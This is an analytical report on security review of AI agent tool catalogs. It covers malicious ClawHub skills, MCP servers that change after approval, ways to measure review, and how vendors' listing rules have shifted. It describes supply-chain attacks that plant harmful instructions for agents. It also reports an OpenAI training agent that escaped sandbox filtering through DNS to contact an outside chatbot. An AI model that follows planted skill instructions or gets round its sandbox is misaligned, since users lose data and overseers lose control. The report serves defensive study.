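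The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. Its *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of them, nearly 12%, were malicious, and attributes 335 of those to one campaign. Other investigators published different totals, including those in OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) and Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*. Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub’s AI Plugin Ecosystem* reports a count by SlowMist, which monitors threats to cryptocurrency users.

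| Investigator | Malicious skills | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub in about the first days of February |
| OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Uploads from seven accounts, January 27 to February 2 |
| SlowMist, reported by Crowdfund Insider | 472 | Skills named in alerts to its clients |
| Koi, second count | 824 | Findings up to February 16, when ClawHub had over 10,700 skills |
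| Antiy CERT | At least 1,184 | Malicious skills that had ever appeared on ClawHub |

The investigators counted different things. Koi's first count covers what was on the marketplace at one time, while Antiy CERT's includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. SlowMist, a monitoring company, tallied warnings. The totals also depend on the rules for confirming a case. OpenSourceMalware's total seems to include at least one skill that it marks as not malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 76, because its researchers confirmed each case by hand and didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. They counted renamed copies separately, and attackers made many of these, including 28 versions of the same "auto-updater" published by one account.

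ClawHub removed the largest group of malicious skills quickly. OpenSourceMalware's post, updated through February 3, lists the account behind 354 of the 386 skills it covers as deleted, only days after most of the uploads. But the post says that most of the malicious skills were still available in OpenClaw's public GitHub repository, and that its investigators had contacted the administrators several times before getting an answer. Antiy CERT found that the operators had hidden some malicious skills from search but had missed others.

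The marketplace also changed its procedures. Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills* dates a new feature for reporting skills to February 2 or 3. On February 7, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. OpenClaw explains that each skill gets one of three results:

- If the scan finds it benign, ClawHub approves it automatically.
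- If the scan finds it suspicious, ClawHub adds a warning but leaves it available.
- If the scan finds it malicious, ClawHub blocks downloads immediately.

ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that these scans wouldn't catch everything, especially skills that use ordinary language to tell an agent to do something harmful.

The new procedures missed some malicious skills. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that were still available at some point between February and May. ClawHub's audit had passed one that used the same kind of fake requirement as more than 300 of the February skills. Another contained so much meaningless text that it exceeded some scanners' size limits. People could still download that skill in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had publicly described it in March. OpenClaw deleted all five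 and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's product, so it gains when customers think marketplace scanning is inadequate, but its claims about the five skills and their removal are specific enough for OpenClaw to dispute.

ClawHub's operators were evidently willing to remove what others reported to them, but were less successful at finding it themselves. Outside security companies also reported the FakeGit and MIOU campaigns. On June 1, ClawHub added NVIDIA as another partner for screening skills.

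*From Instructions to Exploits* gives a rough measure of later removals. Of the 627 malicious skills it identified in a collection from April 20, 2026, only 23 were still identifiable on July 15, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 as malicious or suspicious. That is a large improvement, but comparing two dates 86 days apart doesn't show whether a skill disappeared after one day or 80, or whether ClawHub or the skill's publisher removed it.

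Reviewers with little time could start with the most popular skills, since the top 10% received 46.93% of all downloads, according to *After the Party* (2026). But a high download count is poor evidence that a skill is safe, because the attackers on ClawHub inflated the counts for their own skills.

### Servers that change after approval

The npm package postmark-mcp, the altered copy of Postmark's email server mentioned earlier, shows why a single review isn't enough. Its earlier versions were clean, but in September 2025 its publisher released a new version with a line that copied users' emails to the publisher. Checking the publisher's account again wouldn't have helped, since the same publisher had released the clean versions. Comparing the new code with the old could have exposed the added line.

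For a remote server, the reviewer usually has no code to compare, and the operator can replace the program without editing the listing. A reviewer can see a new tool or a rewritten description, but other changes are hidden. The invoice server's operator, for example, could add code that saves every invoice for himself while leaving the two reading tools and their descriptions unchanged. Bustan points out that even a public repository is weak evidence, because the operator may be running different code from what he publishes.

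*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces this weakness to the protocol. MCP doesn't require a server to prove its identity cryptographically or to show that its contents are unchanged, so clients trust a server based on its address or its location on the user's machine.

A program can also change its behaviour without changing its own files. One of the skills that Unit 42 found, money-radar, presented itself as a financial adviser. Each time somebody used it, it fetched a list of products and referral links from its publisher's website. The publisher could change what the agent recommended, and earn commission on it, without releasing a new version for ClawHub to scan.

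Repeated scans, fixed versions and signatures each deal with part of this problem. With a fixed version, a client runs one release of a package and ignores later ones. A cryptographic signature shows who approved a file and whether anyone has altered it since.

| Check | What it can detect or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a package again | Malware in a new version, or old malware that the scanner has since learned to recognise | Harm done between scans, and anything the scanner doesn't recognise |
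| Reading a remote server's tool list again | New tools and changed descriptions | Changes in the code behind the same list |
| Fixing the version | Unreviewed updates to a local server | Harmful code already in that version, and instructions it fetches while running |
| Checking a signature | Files that somebody altered after the publisher signed them | A dishonest publisher, or a thief who has the publisher's key |

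None of these checks would have been enough to protect users from postmark-mcp. Pinning the version would have kept existing users on a clean release, but new users might have chosen the harmful one. A signature wouldn't have helped if the publisher had signed the harmful version himself. Daily scanning would have helped only if the scanner had flagged the extra line as suspicious, even though the program's job is to send email.

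Pinning a server to one version also blocks fixes, so somebody has to review each new release and decide when to adopt it. Many users never make that decision. Li and Gao note that a common way of starting local servers can fetch the latest version from npm each time it runs. Even a pinned server may download the newest version of another developer's code. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) includes this weakness in its survey of MCP servers.

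For remote servers, a client could store a fingerprint of the approved tool list and ask for a new review when the list changes. This would catch the developer who adds a payment tool to the invoice server a month after approval, but not the one who secretly saves the invoices. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that inspects the tool list before an agent starts work, and concluded that it was no substitute for a detector trained on records of what happened during the session.

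Outside reviewers have trouble keeping up with remote servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and reported a turnover of 41.6% within three days. Its researchers could run their full set of tests on only 414 of them, because the others rejected the requests, gave unusable answers or went offline. A weekly scan would be out of date for many servers before the next one began.

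### How to measure whether review works

The most useful single figure would be the time from a harmful version's publication to its removal. For a server that changes after approval, this should be measured from the harmful version, not the original listing. Suppose the invoice server begins stealing keys on March 1, a researcher reports it on March 20, and the catalog's operator removes it on March 21. The operator could say it acted within a day, but users were in danger for 20 days. Publishing both intervals would show whether the delay came from finding the server or from acting on the report.

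An average over removed servers would make the directory look better than it is, because it leaves out harmful servers that nobody has found. Researchers therefore also need to know what reviewers miss. *Same Name, Different Server* began to measure this by inspecting 120 files in which its scanner had found nothing. Two of them (1.7%) contained a real problem, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.9%. One person made all the judgements.

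This method works for common coding mistakes but poorly for rare malware. If 1% of the servers in a directory are malicious and its scanner catches 90% of those, only about one in a thousand of the servers it passes is malicious. A sample of 120 passed servers would probably contain no malicious ones, and researchers would need to inspect around 10,000 by hand to find ten.

A directory's operator could find out with less work how well its reviewers catch bad servers by letting outsiders submit test servers. These would break the rules in realistic ways without collecting anybody's data, and some would follow the rules at first and break them after a later change. The reviewers shouldn't know which submissions were tests. The operator could then calculate separate detection rates for new and changed servers, and use a sample of ordinary submissions to measure the false-alarm rate.

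The official registry already dates each listing and status change but has no fixed categories for the reasons. ClawHub shows version histories and scan results. If both published the reason for each removal and the number of installations before it, outsiders could compare the two. A catalog that finds most harmful versions within hours could protect the people who rely on it. If finding them usually takes weeks, employers would do better to approve versions themselves and limit what each server can reach.

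## Whether operators keep restrictions when competitors are more open

A catalog's rules protect users only while its operator keeps them, and an operator that keeps them can lose customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude tools that make payments. If one of them dropped that rule, an accounts department that wanted its assistant to pay invoices would have a reason to switch to that company, and the other would have a reason to drop the rule too.

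Some people expect restrictions to weaken because an assistant with more connections can do more work, so each vendor wants a large catalog, and careful review slows its growth. Sacra's *Marketplace Lets Cline Orchestrate Workflows*, a piece of investor research, argues that a marketplace let the coding agent Cline work with project trackers, cloud consoles and monitoring dashboards without building each connection itself. Anthropic promises in its *Partnership FAQ* never to charge for a listing and warns that review times vary with the length of the queue. It therefore earns nothing directly from a new connector, but a developer waiting in the queue may launch on a rival's assistant first. A vendor under this pressure can lower its standards without announcing it, by granting more exceptions, replacing human reviewers with scans, or turning connections on by default.

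Others expect restrictions to hold, because large employers pay for many of the accounts and want to control where their data goes. A theft like the one through Drift makes these employers more cautious. GitHub's newer allowlist, which can check addresses and commands as well as names, fits this argument. Outside services may also limit what they offer, so a catalog can gain entries that each do little. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported in March that partner companies had limited what their ChatGPT apps could do.

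### Anthropic's rules before and after April 2026

Anthropic's earlier MCP Directory Policy covered only servers. On April 15, 2026, Anthropic published the Software Directory Policy, which lists the MCP policy as its prior version and extends the rules to plugins, skills and other software. The table compares the clauses that most affect what a listed tool may do.

| Subject | MCP Directory Policy (undated) | Software Directory Policy (April 15, 2026) | Change |
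|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money | Bans it | Bans it unless Anthropic gives written permission | Same ban, with a stated route to an exception |
| Automation across unrelated services | Bans it, with limited exceptions and a warning to users | Has no such rule | Looser |
| Images, video and audio | Bans tools that generate them, except design tools limited to "non-human-like" visuals | Bans generating them with AI models, but allows design tools that don't mainly sell image generation | Looser |
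| Advertising | Has no such rule | Bans it unless Anthropic gives written permission | Stricter |
| Hidden or encoded instructions | Has no specific rule | Bans them | Stricter |
| Claude's memory and past chats | Servers "should not" try to access them | Software "must not" extract them, or the user's files | Stricter |
| Making Claude call other tools | Servers "should not" do this | Software "must not" do this unless the user wants it | Firmer, with a new exception |
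| Speed and availability | Requires both | Has no such rule | Looser |

Ending the ban on cross-service automation matters most for what an AI system can reach. Under the earlier policy, an invoice server could work with the accounting service but could not also update a customer database and post in a chat app. Anthropic allowed a few exceptions and promised to tell users that it hadn't reviewed the outside connections. The new policy contains neither the ban nor that promise.

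Anthropic gives no reason for the change. Competition could explain it, but so could the policy's wider scope. A plugin can combine several connectors, and the new policy explicitly lets plugins use any connector approved in the directory, so the old ban would have been awkward to keep.

By June 19, the directory included the automation services Zapier, IFTTT and Make, according to DirJournal's *The Claude Connectors List, Organized by People Who Build Directories (2026)* (2026). Zapier's connector reaches over 8,000 apps. DirJournal doesn't say when each service was added, so some may have entered earlier as exceptions.

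Anthropic kept the ban on moving money almost word for word. It could presumably always have made exceptions, but it now openly provides for them. One may already be on DirJournal's list, which includes a connector from the brokerage Interactive Brokers, described as a way to "trade, invest, analyze, and manage global markets". This description doesn't show whether Claude can place an order through the connector or only prepare one. The ban also restricts less if a user can reach a payment service through an automation connector, which seems possible with 8,000 apps available.

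Anthropic mostly tightened its rules against deception, advertising and snooping, and loosened some of its rules on what tools can do. Rules against deception, advertising and snooping lose a vendor little business, since few customers want advertisements or hidden instructions in their assistant, while limits on what tools can do exclude tools that customers want. This pattern somewhat supports the prediction that competition will weaken restrictions, although Anthropic has kept its payment ban, which is probably one of the rules that lose it the most business.

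### Catalog growth at Anthropic and OpenAI

DirJournal, whose publisher runs web directories, counted 369 entries in Claude's directory on June 19, 2026, up from about 50 at the start of the year. The growth figure is rough because DirJournal also attributes the "50-plus" count to coverage from early March. It also lists Jotform and several other connectors under two categories, so there may be fewer than 369 distinct connectors. DirJournal cites a separate count by the analytics company Bloomberry, which found 310 companies with official connectors.

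In July, Anthropic itself reported over 950 servers. If the two totals measure the same thing, the directory more than doubled in about six weeks, but Anthropic may count differently. Part of the growth may also reflect lighter review, if Anthropic admitted many connectors as "Community" entries, which need only pass an automatic scan. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many entries have each label.

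OpenAI opened its directory to outside developers on December 17, 2025, and required review before publication, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). By late March, the directory had more than 300 integrations, Bloomberg reported, though app makers complained that users had trouble finding them.

OpenAI has shown little sign of loosening its payment rules. At launch, apps could send customers to the seller's website or app to buy physical goods, and the company was exploring other ways for developers to earn money, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025). In November 2026, sales were still limited to physical goods.

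OpenAI's reviewers also continue to reject submissions. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that OpenAI had rejected his app because its test cases gave wrong results. He said the tests all passed when he ran them, and he found no sign in his logs that anyone had tested his server. His complaint suggests that review still keeps some apps out, but it doesn't show that the review is careful.

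After a plugin is first published, OpenAI lets eligible changes to the plugin's server go live once they pass automated checks. Developers need to upload a new package only if they change the plugin's description or its written instructions for the model. This saves work for developers and reviewers, but it loosens OpenAI's restrictions only if people at the company used to review such changes.

### Google Cloud's new default

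Google Cloud changed a default, but counting its servers would not reveal the change. Its first managed MCP servers covered Google Maps, BigQuery, Compute Engine and Kubernetes, according to Techzine's *Google Cloud offers managed MCP servers for BigQuery*. heise online's *Google integrates Model Context Protocol into cloud services* reported at the time that administrators could set an organisation-wide policy and switch individual services on or off.

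According to Google Cloud's *Organization policy control of MCP servers deprecation*, customers lost the ability to control MCP servers through organization policy on March 17, 2026, a month after Google announced the change. The same day, Google Cloud began making a product's MCP server available automatically whenever a customer enabled the product. Customers had previously enabled MCP separately. Google now offers more than 50 managed servers, so the default affects many more services than it would have at launch.

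Administrators can still stop people and agents from using MCP by writing rules in Google's permissions system, and nobody can call an MCP tool in a project without a specific permission. Before March, a product's MCP server stayed off until somebody enabled it. Now, if an administrator does nothing, only permissions limit access to it. Google doesn't explain the change in its notices. The change fits both arguments about competition, because Google made connections easier for everyone while still letting business customers refuse them.

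### Two withdrawn catalogs

Google also withdrew MCP from one of its catalogs. The registry entered preview on December 10, 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes*. Customers could use it to find, govern and monitor MCP servers from Google or their own organisation. Google deprecated the MCP support on April 30, 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for July 30, after which customers could no longer use the registry to list servers or turn them on and off.

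Google Cloud suggests Agent Registry instead, a central catalog that covers AI agents as well as MCP servers and tools. It gives no reason for the switch and mentions no security problem. This was probably a product merger, since two catalogs for the same servers would have been confusing. The notices concern the registry's management functions, and nothing in them indicates that any server stopped running.

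Users of Cline's rebuilt VS Code extension can no longer browse or install servers from a marketplace inside it. The change looks similar to the previous example, but Cline named no replacement. Users can still add servers themselves unless an administrator forbids it, so the change removed a list of selected servers without cutting off access to them.

Cline doesn't give a safety reason for this. Cline's *Deprecations* explains why the company is dropping three other features but doesn't mention the marketplace. One of the three is .clineignore, a file that told the agent which project files not to load automatically. Cline is removing it because users might mistake it for real protection, so the company does sometimes give security reasons for dropping features.

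The likelier explanation is that Cline rebuilt its extension. Cline's website still linked to the marketplace in May, when Huang (2026) announced the new software in *Introducing Cline SDK*. The company then moved its extension, which over 11 million developers had installed, to the new software. Cline calls this its biggest overhaul of the extension and says it had to withdraw a first attempt because so much broke. The marketplace may not have been worth rebuilding.

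The overhaul also left some controls oddly named. The setting "mcpMarketplaceEnabled", for example, now determines whether staff may use any locally configured server. An administrator who once turned it off just to hide the marketplace might now be blocking all of these servers unintentionally. But Cline checks approved local servers only by name, and an empty allowlist permits them all. Cline would probably have made these checks stricter if security had been its reason for withdrawing the marketplace.

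### OpenAI's pause on tool use

In September 2026, OpenAI restricted its most capable models directly and doesn't appear to have changed its plugin directory. The incident that led to the restrictions began on September 20, when OpenAI was training an agent to find obscure information without internet access. The agent exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the agent sent a test question about France and then 18 requests for help with its task. An automatic shutdown didn't trigger, and staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after receiving the alert.

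OpenAI ended that training run. On September 25 it announced that it was also pausing other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" (inference is running a model to get its output) for its most capable models. OpenAI didn't say how long the pause would last, which other models it covered, or whether it applied only to tools with internet access, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reported that the pause affected only internal development and that ChatGPT and the public API kept running.

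OpenAI disclosed on October 23 that it had ended the pause and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that internal use of the models resumed the same day. It dates the incident to September 2 instead of September 20.

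OpenAI kept one restriction after its pause in training. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, it intends to train its most advanced models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards. It had previously kept a few connections open for services such as logging and authentication. When it set AI agents to attack its own training systems, they found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of those services. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and by late October they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to those weaknesses.

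Removing plugins from the directory wouldn't have stopped the agent, because it escaped through a network fault, not a listed tool. Customers would have lost their plugins, and the fault would have remained. OpenAI did use a different kind of list after the incident, limiting web requests to approved sites, NDTV Profit reports.

OpenAI's training pause is modest evidence that a developer will accept restrictions its competitors haven't adopted. It lasted six days from the announcement, and customers kept their products, so OpenAI lost research time but probably few sales. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, told reporters that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or patch the problem and resume as fast as possible. The continuing ban on internet access is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI kept it after the emergency. The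 pause was also OpenAI's second in three months, and the company expected to "hit pause" again, according to Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

No operator appears to have used a tool directory to restrain a misbehaving AI system. In the nearest cases, Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace and ClawHub removed malicious skills, but the danger came from a compromised app or a dishonest publisher. Still, if a public version of ChatGPT began sending harmful emails through one mail plugin, OpenAI could disable that plugin while it worked on the model.

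### How to tell loosening from growth

A catalog can add servers faster without relaxing its rules. Suppose it receives 100 submissions one January and rejects 40, then receives 1,000 the next January and rejects 400. It lists ten times as many new servers, but its standards may not have changed. If it instead rejects only 100 of the 1,000, the reviewers may have become more lenient, or developers may have learned to follow the rules.

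Outsiders could help separate these explanations by submitting the same test servers every six months. One might pay invoices, another might move data between unrelated services, and a third might only read data. If the operator rejects the payment server in January and accepts an identical one in July, its standards for that kind of tool have changed. The operator could also help by publishing how many exceptions it grants to each ban and what share of new entries a person has reviewed. For Anthropic, the number of written permissions for payment tools would be especially informative, because exceptions could become routine without any change to the ban in the policy.

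Showing that competition caused a change is harder. A vendor that dropped a ban weeks after its main rival did would seem to be following the market, but Anthropic's rule on cross-service automation disappeared when the company began to cover a new kind of product. Records of vendors' reasons would be better evidence, but vendors rarely publish them. Researchers could instead compare the plans that one vendor sells. If business customers prefer vendors that give them control, their administrators should gain new ways to refuse tools even as the vendor accepts more tools for everyone else. Freelancers on individual plans have no administrator to use those controls, so they would get the larger catalog without the added protection.
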